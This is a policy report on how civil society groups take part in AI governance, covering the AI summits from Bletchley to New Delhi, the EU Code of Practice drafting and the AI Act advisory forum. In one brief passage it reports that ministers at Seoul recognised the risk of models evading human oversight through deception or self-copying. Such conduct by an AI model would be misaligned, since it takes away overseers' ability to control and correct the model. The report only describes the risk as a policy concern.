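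Later research raises more alarm but is not much more conclusive. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They counted 249 instances and called capture an emergency. But 25 of the articles came from a collection that experts had compiled of stories about regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those articles and in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they agreed completely on 21 of the 100 and not at all on 35. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs, but their list is a useful guide to what officials should watch for.

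Written consultations offer a more direct test of whether outside groups bring anything new. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Civil society groups cited more of every kind of source, including research, law and government documents. Trade associations also cited more than individual companies did, particularly legal and government sources, so companies may leave the detailed argument to their associations.

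Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can overwhelm regulators with technical information through comments alone. They note that businesses have other advantages, including lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. Citation counts also don't show whether the sources are good or whether an official read them. Civil society groups, like businesses, often cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations responsible for more than half of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

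Inviting more groups can therefore bring regulators evidence that companies don't supply, but it doesn't fully protect against capture. Company money reaches some of the invited groups. One of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at a conference on AI fairness how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. Companies also meet officials privately and offer jobs to former officials, away from any roundtable. Rules on disclosure and later employment address these practices more directly, although most of the interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough.

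### The case for small, specialist groups

The most obvious reason to keep a group narrow is that frontier AI is technically difficult. A person who does not know how developers train and test a model will struggle to judge whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability. Companies have much of this knowledge, and Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable for that reason.

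Technical experts can settle fewer policy questions than they sometimes suggest. An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but she has no special authority on how many failures the public should accept. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. Another interviewee said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date. A government can reduce this problem by having specialists advise on what a test measures and a broader group discuss what should happen to a model that fails it.

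The need for speed justifies consulting only a narrow group more in some situations than in others. Companies release new models every few months, and a careful consultation can take longer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that engagement can slow policy down and call for research into faster methods. If testers find that a model about to go on sale gives reliable instructions for a weapon, officials should not wait for 100 written responses before acting.

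But a government in a hurry also depends more on whoever already has expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to regulatory capture. They know they lack expertise, so they turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the outcome. Most decisions about frontier AI are also less urgent than an emergency over one model. The UK government announced the Bletchley summit almost five months beforehand, which left enough time to consult on the agenda before setting it.

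Secrecy is a harder problem. A full report on how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help an attacker, so a charity with no secure computers should not receive it. The usual solution is to give some outside members security clearance. Britain already does something similar with its Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer outside government who can read secret material and publishes reports on how the laws work. An AI equivalent could check whether officials had good grounds for a decision without publishing the dangerous details.

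Clearance has drawbacks. Vetting takes time and can exclude foreign nationals and people with a history of protest. Clearance also weakens the link between a representative and the people she represents. In some British court cases, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see secret evidence against a person, and afterwards they generally cannot discuss the case with that person. Similarly, a union official who had read a secret test report could tell her members that she was satisfied or worried, but not why. Cleared members are therefore most useful if the government also publishes as much as it safely can, including which kinds of danger it tested for, whether the model passed and what the company then changed.

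The last argument is that larger meetings give each guest less time to speak. In a two-hour meeting, 12 guests can speak for ten minutes each, but 29 guests get about four. Larger meetings tend to become a series of prepared statements, with no time for anyone to ask a follow-up question or change their mind. This is a good reason to limit the number of seats but, as at Bletchley, it does not settle who should fill them. Umbrella groups can choose a delegate between them, so that officials don't pick the critics they find easiest to deal with.

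Staged consultation addresses several of these arguments. A government writing a rule on testing models before release could begin with an open consultation on which harms to test for and how much risk is tolerable. A small group that included outsiders with security clearance could then design the tests. Officials would publish the draft without its dangerous details, explain how they had used the earlier responses, and invite a last round of comments. In an emergency, they could act first and consult within a fixed period afterwards. This takes more work than a single roundtable, and it would fail if the small group could quietly reopen questions settled in the open consultation. But it lets the most people take part at the early stage, which Wei's interviewee thought most important.

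### Who elected civil society?

A minister can object that civil society groups have no mandate, because nobody elects them and most advocacy groups depend on a small number of funders whose interests may differ from those of the public. Critics often direct this objection at only one side of the argument over AI risk, but it applies to both.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has funded several groups that work on catastrophic risk, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety. Both groups and Open Philanthropy itself had places at Bletchley. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models such groups want governments to test. A minister who heard the same warning from all three organisations would have less independent confirmation than their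 number suggests. These ties do not prove that the researchers changed their views to please a funder, since a donor may choose people who already agree.

Rights and accountability groups have similar dependencies. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute and is its main funder. The Mozilla Foundation owns a company that earns most of its income from Google, which pays to be the Firefox browser's default search engine. Connected by Data campaigns for public participation in decisions about data and AI and also organises participation exercises, so it has a professional interest in governments holding more of them.

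Trade unions have a better answer to the objection, since their members pay for them and can vote out their leaders. But unions still represent only some of the people affected. Fewer than a quarter of UK employees belong to one, and a union may defend its members' jobs even when that harms people looking for work.

The objection is a decisive reason not to give such groups a veto, but a much weaker reason not to listen to them. A well-documented case of wrongful dismissal by algorithm is evidence regardless of who paid for the research, just as a company's test results can be accurate even though the public did not elect the company. Officials can ask every participant, including companies and academics, to declare who funds them, whom they claim to speak for and how they arrived at their position. Ministers who cite funding only when they want to exclude a critic are selecting participants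 by their views rather than policing conflicts of interest.

### Asking the public directly

A government that distrusts intermediaries can consult members of the public instead. For the People's Panel on AI, the citizens' jury at the AI Fringe in 2023, Connected by Data recruited 11 people by lot to reflect the diversity of the population. They questioned experts before agreeing on their recommendations.

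The panel wanted a global body for AI in which citizens would work with governments and impartial experts. For the UK, it recommended a system of governance with citizens central to decisions, and a programme to raise public awareness of AI. It also wanted panels like itself to continue. In the paper that followed the AI Fringe, its members had their own chapter alongside chapters for academia, civil society and industry.

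These recommendations show that people with no background in AI could form views on how to govern it after a few days of discussion. But the recommendations deal mainly with who should make decisions, and give a minister little help in choosing between work on biological weapons and work on biased hiring software. The setting may also have influenced the panel's call for more participation, since its members had spent their time at an event meant to broaden participation, with organisers who campaign for it.

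Eleven people are too few to measure public opinion. Even if they were chosen at random, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 30 percentage points either way. A small panel is useful for the reasons its members give and for showing whether evidence changes their minds. Belgium organised a larger panel in early 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends to discuss AI.

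Some panels do not use a lottery. Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University ran three AI roadshows in Salford and Stockport from July 2022 and recruited nine citizens there. After two days of training, the nine questioned technology businesses and researchers about their ideas and products in four sessions. Members said afterwards that they felt more confident about challenging such people. People who volunteer at an AI roadshow are probably more interested in AI than their neighbours, so the nine could not represent Greater Manchester as a whole. But their task was to scrutinise particular products, and training and persistence may matter more for that than statistical representativeness.

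Surveys have the opposite strengths. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of 3,513 UK residents, in which 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about two percentage points, so the ten-point rise is unlikely to be chance. The survey also found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Birhane and colleagues cite the 72% figure, together with American surveys, as evidence that the public wants stronger rules than the industry does.

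The figures support that general claim, and they make it harder for a minister to dismiss calls for regulation as the concern of a few campaign groups. But the question asked about a power to stop serious harm without mentioning possible drawbacks, such as higher prices, slower medical research or companies moving abroad, and people might have answered differently if it had. "Laws and regulations" could also mean anything from a ban on deepfakes to a licence for training large models. A government could improve on this by asking people to choose between specific options with stated drawbacks, or by surveying them before and after they hear arguments from both sides.

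Survey respondents and former panel members are also unlikely to notice if officials weaken a proposal eight months later, so ministers still need organised groups, even though they question those groups' mandate.

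## Did the summits after Bletchley include more people?

Governments held three more AI summits after Bletchley, in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The organisers listed far fewer civil society groups at Seoul than at Bletchley, included many more in Paris, and opened the New Delhi summit to the general public. Civil society had little access to leaders at any of them. Critics of the later summits say that frontier safety became a lower priority as attendance grew.

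| | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Reliable AI for more users, greener AI, effective and inclusive global governance | Wider access to AI, especially for countries outside the West |
| Recorded attendance | 50 governments and organisations | More than 1,000 people | 600,000 people |
| Consultation beforehand | A UK event, mostly for businesses | Online consultation of 11,661 people; consultation of over 200 experts; contact groups | Working groups, expert groups and accredited events |
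| Civil society and the leaders' sessions | None announced | A few guests at the plenary; no part in negotiations | Kept out on the day of the prime minister's speech |
| Final text on inclusion | Promise to include "a wide range of international stakeholders" | Recognition of the need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" | Recognition of multistakeholder cooperation |

### Seoul's shorter guest list

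The UK and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, which was held partly online. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has the same four headings as the list for Bletchley, so the two lists are easy to compare.

| Heading | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
| Industry | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |
| Governments | 27 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
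| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |

Academia and civil society had been the largest group at Bletchley, but now had nine organisations, half as many as industry. Six of the nine had been on the Bletchley list: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Mila. The newcomers were two Korean universities and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems. The list again included no trade union, and of the five rights and accountability groups at Bletchley, only the Ada Lovelace Institute remained.

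The Seoul list may be incomplete, because it omits eight countries whose ministers signed the summit's ministerial statement, including Kenya, Nigeria and the Netherlands. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the organisers used the same invitation list as for Bletchley and that attendance fell. Some of the missing groups may therefore have declined an invitation. CSIS adds that the hosts billed Seoul as a "mini summit", so a shorter list would be expected, but this does not explain why the number of attendees from academia and civil society fell so much more than the number from industry.

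Civil society also had less access to the leaders at the next summit, in Seoul. At Bletchley, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had challenged the heads of government in person. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* announced an online leaders' session with "a select number of global industry leaders" and mentioned no one from civil society. The government's programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) included academia and civil society only in the ministers' session the next day.

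A week before the summit, Michelle Donelan, still the technology secretary, asked for views at a London event for more than 50 senior business representatives. The host, techUK (2024), put the heads of the British Academy and the Ada Lovelace Institute and a professor from the Alan Turing Institute on the panel. All three organisations had been at Bletchley. Donelan said she wanted the conversation to shape the government's approach, but, as with the pre-Summit engagement in 2023, the discussion came too late to change much.

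South Korean groups had a stronger complaint. On 20 May, the day before the summit, six of them issued a joint statement in Korean and English (Minbyun, *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범*, 2024). Minbyun is an association of progressive lawyers, and the other signatories included People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the digital rights group Jinbonet. They welcomed the summit's aims but said the organisers had not properly disclosed who was taking part and had not invited groups critical of South Korea's AI policies. They wanted an open forum instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries". The published list partly supports them, since its only Korean entries under academia and civil society are the two universities.

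The next day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. They promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance, but set no number, date or procedure (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, Australian government, 2024). Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which did attend, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the lack of union and civil society representation at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied".

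### How France consulted before Paris

The French government consulted far more people than the hosts of the two earlier summits. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), more than 800 people from governments, companies, research and non-governmental organisations joined contact groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024, and about 100 preparatory events took place around the world. France also worked with a partnership of research institutes, the French Digital Council, the non-profit Future Society and the participation platform Make.org, which ran one consultation for citizens and another for experts.

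The citizens' consultation was open to anyone online from 16 September to 4 November 2024. According to its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes on one another's proposals. The participants volunteered, so they were not a representative sample. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* lists the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent among the supporters.

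The analysts grouped similar proposals into ideas, then separated those with broad support from those that divided voters. Popular ideas were those made up of proposals that more than 63% of voters favoured. The table lists the six popular ideas with the most proposals, each beside the closest passage in the leaders' statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

| Popular idea | Proposals | Nearest passage in the Paris statement |
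|---|---|---|
| Monitor the spread of AI and keep it under human control | 34 | General support for "human-centric" and safe AI; no mention of human control |
| Limit AI to specific uses and sectors | 27 | None |
| Agree common ethics and global governance | 20 | Renewed commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| Train people to use AI ethically and recognise its biases | 17 | Plans to study AI's effects on training and education |
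| Protect democracy from AI-generated falsehoods and interference | 13 | Promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity |
| Strengthen laws on the use of AI | 12 | No new law proposed |

The number of proposals for an idea is only a rough guide to how much people cared about it. The largest group contained 56 proposals to simplify paperwork with AI, but voters were divided on these, as they were on 14 proposals to stop using AI altogether. Among the ideas that were popular with voters, the most common was to prevent both abuses and a "potential loss of control", and to keep AI out of human decisions, which combined worries about present and future systems.

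The leaders' statement contained little on that idea. The consultation and the statement matched most closely on subjects the French government had already chosen. For example, ten popular proposals concerned AI's environmental impact, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. But greener AI was already one of France's objectives for the summit, so the signatories would probably have included it without any consultation.

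The timing also limited what participants could change. The consultation's report is dated 21 November 2024, and Make.org was to pass the results to the summit's working groups, which had been meeting for months. By the time of the Seoul summit, French officials had told CSIS that safety would be one of only five topics. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research charity, noted in *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* that a French official had promised an open preparation phase but had not explained how to join the working groups.

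The expert consultation reached some of the people missing from Bletchley. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes contributions from more than 200 people and organisations, including unions, on five continents. The contributors asked for a report card on whether AI companies had kept their commitments, and for clear thresholds at which oversight would begin. The Paris signatories only "noted" the companies' voluntary commitments, and proposed neither a report card nor thresholds.

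At the summit itself, the first day was a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and the second was for heads of state and government. The organisers planned to have some civil society guests at the second day's plenary. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of copyright licences, spoke on an official panel and found a "welcome diversity" of civil society voices there. But it acknowledged in *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025) that groups like it did not draft declarations or sit "in the negotiating room". On Arnstein's ladder, the French programme was still consultation, though on a much larger scale.

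### Why did the UK and US refuse to sign?

Sixty signatories endorsed the Paris statement, including China, India, the European Union and the African Union Commission, but the UK and the US did not. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical detail on global governance and was too weak on national security. Five months later, a minister repeated that explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that the UK had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit (Twycross, 2025).

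The British government's explanation for refusing to sign the declaration fits the text, which does not mention national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute struggled to identify what in the statement the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it had followed the Trump administration, but the trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it hoped British companies would keep opportunities to work with American partners.

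The US gave no reasons, the Law Gazette reported. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says that American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the objection to diversity language as widespread speculation. But Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, as Shivaram (2025) reported in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*.

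If the reports about the US are right, the language of inclusion that attracted dozens of countries was part of the reason the US, which has the most advanced AI companies, did not sign the statement. The UK's objection was different, and closer to that of groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign because it thought the statement was vague and unambitious.

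### Open doors in New Delhi

New Delhi was the first of these summits that people could attend without an invitation. Alanoca and Okolo report 600,000 recorded participants, compared with about 1,000 in Paris. But New Delhi was a different kind of event, attended by many members of the public and young people showing their businesses. The attendance figure doesn't measure how many people had any contact with the governments' discussions.

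The fullest account of civil society's part comes from Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, who work for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026) credits the Indian government with setting up working groups and expert groups before the India AI Impact Summit, accrediting events organised by others, and including civil society sessions in the main programme. The researchers' own side event drew more than 400 people. Their project paid for four dozen academics and civil society experts to travel to India, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*.

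On the day India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and senior executives, civil society "was not permitted to attend". Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which governments increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but keep them out of decisions on the agenda and the outcome. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, made a similar complaint on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. She also pointed out that the summit's dates clashed with Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

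Opening the summit to more people did not ensure that Indian rights groups took part. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* called Indian civil society's participation "relatively sparse", especially among human rights groups, and linked this to wider restrictions on such groups in the country. In a rough search of the agenda, its author found that the titles of the main sessions mostly avoided terms such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste". This shows which subjects the organisers chose to advertise, though not what speakers said.

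Others saw benefits in the open format. A UN Foundation official told Devex that she had had "amazing conversations" with young Indians who were using AI for businesses and social projects. Another participant, however, thought the event's size had reinforced the divisions between the technology, development and civil society sectors (Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*).

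More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including the US, which had rejected the Paris text. Hickok and colleagues welcome the declaration's support for wider access to AI and for locally useful systems, but object that it neglects human rights and creates no way to check whether governments and companies keep their voluntary commitments. Amnesty International was more critical, saying the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop harmful practices such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated decisions on welfare (JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026)).

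### Did frontier safety lose out to wider participation?

Critics argue that the summits focused less on safety as they grew. Around 100 people met at Bletchley to discuss misuse and loss of control. More than ten times as many went to Paris, where safety was one topic among several, and the New Delhi summit was larger still and concentrated on access and economic development. CSIS thought that having more than 100 countries in Paris made consensus much harder. After the Seoul summit, Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute had praised the summits as the only international forum where safety dominated the agenda, so each subject the hosts added made them less distinctive.

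The official texts changed greatly between the Seoul and Paris summits. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself. Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to propose thresholds, before the Paris summit, at which such risks would become severe. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories commended the two earlier summits' work on safety, then turned to other subjects.

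But attendance does not explain the change well. The hosts had already widened the agenda at Seoul, where fewer groups attended, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this had diluted the focus on safety. Some of the pressure to widen it came from business. At the London event, techUK's members asked ministers to look beyond the safety of advanced models to matters such as the mutual recognition of standards. The Seoul ministers still produced the detailed language on severe risks, so a wider agenda did not prevent serious work on frontier AI.

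In Paris, the citizens consulted wanted AI kept under human control, and the experts wanted thresholds and a check on companies' promises. The leaders moved the summit away from safety, though neither group had asked for that. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote French AI and announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, while the new US administration wanted lighter regulation. Even with only 100 people, a French summit in February 2025 would probably have had much the same priorities.

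The New Delhi summit supports this reading. Rights groups were among its main critics, though they should have been pleased with the results if civil society's other concerns had displaced frontier safety. Alanoca and Okolo describe both the Paris and New Delhi summits as a shift from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions.

A broader agenda may also have improved the discussion of safety. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that the Seoul summit's main achievement was to include more known harms. He cited an £8.5 million British research programme that covered AI's effects on society, and hoped it would look at work, public services and market power. Work on frontier risks also continued. CSIS reported lively discussion of loss of control at events around the Paris summit. Such side events can keep experts in touch, but they cannot commit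 governments to anything. CSIS also found that many of the companies that had made safety commitments at Seoul had met them. However, none of them presented its safety framework in Paris.

### Reviewing the International AI Safety Report

Civil society groups can also contribute to international work on frontier AI by commenting on the International AI Safety Report, which countries agreed at Bletchley to support. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to manage them. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition a week before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

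Civil society organisations and companies review drafts of the International AI Safety Report, and the published version lists both groups of reviewers. Reviewers of the 2025 edition included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience from civil society, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft from industry. The review gives a small research institute a specific text to correct, which it rarely gets at a summit. The institute can also send comments without a visa or a seat at a leaders' session.

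The review process suits organisations that already read technical research. A union with good evidence about how software treats its members may struggle to contribute if no one has published that evidence in a form the writers can cite. Reviewers also do not control the report's scope. An old, simple program that wrongly stops benefit payments may do serious harm, but it falls outside a report on general-purpose AI. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a reviewer who wants a ban or a new regulator has to argue for it elsewhere. Because the writers decide which comments to accept, readers can see who reviewed the draft but not whose comments changed it.

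Reviewers cannot make governments use the report. Ministers at Seoul noted the interim version and looked forward to the final one, and Bello said the governments there had welcomed the interim version unanimously. The Paris statement did not mention the full report, even though it had come out the week before. Participants in the French citizens' consultation had suggested regular reports on AI modelled on those of the UN's climate science panel, which is close to what Bengio's team was already writing.

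### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has said it will co-host that meeting and hold its own in 2028, but Hickok and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that this was unconfirmed. The summits have no permanent secretariat and no set process for choosing hosts. Each new host can therefore change the rules on who takes part, and civil society groups cannot plan or raise money far ahead. Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for no more summits.

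Cost may limit who can attend. Alanoca and Okolo call Geneva one of the world's most expensive cities and warn that visas will be another barrier. They want the organisers to pay for people who need help, avoid dates that exclude whole regions, and involve civil society in designing the agenda. Hickok and colleagues also propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society would deliberate together instead of in parallel events. That would address the complaint common to all three summits only if the hosts held those sessions before officials finished negotiating the final text.

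## How do the EU, the US and the UN involve civil society in rules for advanced AI?

Outside the AI summits, the EU, the US and the UN run their own processes, which give civil society very different opportunities to take part. In the EU, hundreds of organisations commented on successive drafts of a code for advanced AI models. In the US, senators invited guests to private forums, a federal agency recruited members for a research consortium, and in September 2026 the president signed an agreement with six companies. The UN holds an annual meeting that organisations can apply to attend, but participants do not negotiate a text there.

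### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". A model falls into that category if its training used more than a set amount of computing power, or if the European Commission designates it. The supplier must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

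The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these duties, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. To take part, organisations had to sign up by 25 August 2024 and meet the office's eligibility rules. An opening consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission.

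Participants then joined four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The European Commission planned three drafting rounds. In each, the chairs would discuss a draft with the working groups, and participants could comment at the meeting or in writing within two weeks. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code in July 2025.

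Few participants could speak at the meetings. For the first draft, the chairs invited "a balanced set of stakeholders" to make remarks and gave everyone else interactive tools, according to the Commission notice reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The European Commission said participants could also put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in online polls. But two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that civil society groups could often do little more than react with emojis, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

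With hundreds of people in a meeting, most would have stayed silent under any format, so written comments were the main way to make a detailed argument. These suited groups with staff who could analyse a long technical draft in two or three weeks. Even so, unlike guests at the UK's pre-Summit roundtables, participants could read the proposed wording and object to it while the chairs could still change it.

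### Separate workshops for AI companies

Companies that supply general-purpose models took part in the main meetings, and the European Commission also invited them to special workshops with the chairs, where they could contribute to every stage of the drafting. This was practical because the companies would have to carry out the Code's measures and knew which tests were feasible, but they also had the most to gain from weaker measures.

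Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". The campaigners replied that only a superficial reading of the numbers supported Google. They said that although more than 1,000 stakeholders had expressed interest and nearly 400 organisations had gained approval, the model providers had far more access than the rest. Both claims could be accurate, since a company could be outnumbered in a working group and still have more time with the people writing the text.

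Access seems to have become less equal towards the end of the drafting. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* criticised the Commission for giving a few leading American companies privileged access at that stage. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

The chairs made more time for civil society after the third draft, holding a workshop for these groups on 24 March 2025, six days before the deadline for written comments. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC was grateful for the workshop and praised the chairs' "openness and constructive approach" throughout. Because BEUC was criticising the draft at the time, its praise is useful evidence against the view that the chairs ignored everyone except the companies.

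Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the groups alleged conflicts of interest and had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The groups said the Commission had failed to respond when they raised the matter, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

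### What civil society groups said the third draft weakened

The main dispute over substance was about which risks companies would have to assess. The chairs had sorted risks into two tiers since the first draft. In the third draft, they relabeled the second tier from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. This tier included risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and the use of models to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images.

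Civil society participants wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they acknowledged the chairs' efforts but argued that voluntary measures on these risks could undermine the AI Act. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT's European office told Euronews (2025) that the draft "confirms what many of us had feared".

In the draft, the chairs accepted that the optional risks were serious but explained the change by saying that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, including those on data protection and online platforms, were better suited to dealing with them. The British government had given a similar reason for leaving bias off the agenda at Bletchley. The argument has some force because discrimination often depends on how an organisation uses a model. An employer who screens job applicants with AI knows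 more about the applicants and the decision than the company that trained the model.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that existing laws did not deal adequately with risks that begin in the model. It cited research showing that models' prejudice against speakers of an American dialect can persist or grow as the models get larger, even though larger models understand the dialect better. An employer who buys a hiring tool cannot retrain the underlying model. If the developer never looked for the prejudice, each employer would have to discover it separately, and many would lack the means.

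In its public response, the European Commission mostly discussed procedure. It described each draft as a work in progress that reflected participants' views and announced further discussions. This was a fair description, but it did not answer the objection that the new draft reflected some participants' views much more than others'.

The final Code partly reversed the earlier changes. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must assess four dangers: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more discretion over the result. WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, had asked the Commission to restore outside testing of models as the default. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*,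 WITNESS called the final version "more balanced" than the earlier drafts but thought the Commission had still put the private sector's interests first.

News Media Europe, which represents publishers, also complained, telling Euronews that the third draft had the same copyright problems as the first. Rights groups were therefore not the only participants who failed to get the wording they wanted, though complaints from several sides do not show that the chairs struck the right balance.

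### The AI Act's advisory forum

Drafting the Code was temporary, but the AI Act also requires the Commission to appoint an advisory forum for continuing advice, with a balanced membership from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, called the forum "the only formal mechanism" for civil society to take part in carrying out the Act, in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026).

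The Commission took a long time to set up the AI Act's advisory forum. Applications closed in September 2025, and by April 2026 the AI Office had announced neither the members nor a date for the first meeting. In *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, published by Statewatch, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the office had not given them enough information despite several requests. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which coordinated the letter, said in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that officials lacked structured advice while they worked on guidelines for banned and high-risk uses of AI in the first half of 2026.

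On 1 June 2026 the Commission finally appointed the forum. It chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants to serve for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three European standards organisations. The fundamental rights agency, FRA (2026), announced that the first meeting would be on 19 June.

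EU law requires the forum to exist, which gives civil society a more secure position than an invitation to a roundtable would. But the forum's powers are modest. Its members can write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents national governments, asks for them, and they must publish an annual report on their work. The Commission has no duty to follow their advice or respond to it publicly.

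Frontier AI is also only part of the forum's broad remit. On the same day, the European Commission appointed a separate scientific panel of 60 independent experts to concentrate on general-purpose models, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). This split makes sense if the scientists judge whether a model is dangerous and the forum advises on which dangers matter to people. It would work badly if officials treated every question about frontier models as technical and sent it only to the scientists.

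### Private forums in the US Senate

American officials often ask the public for written comments. For example, the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, and civil society groups, companies and universities replied, Just Security reported. But for advanced AI, politicians and officials have also relied on processes whose participants they choose.

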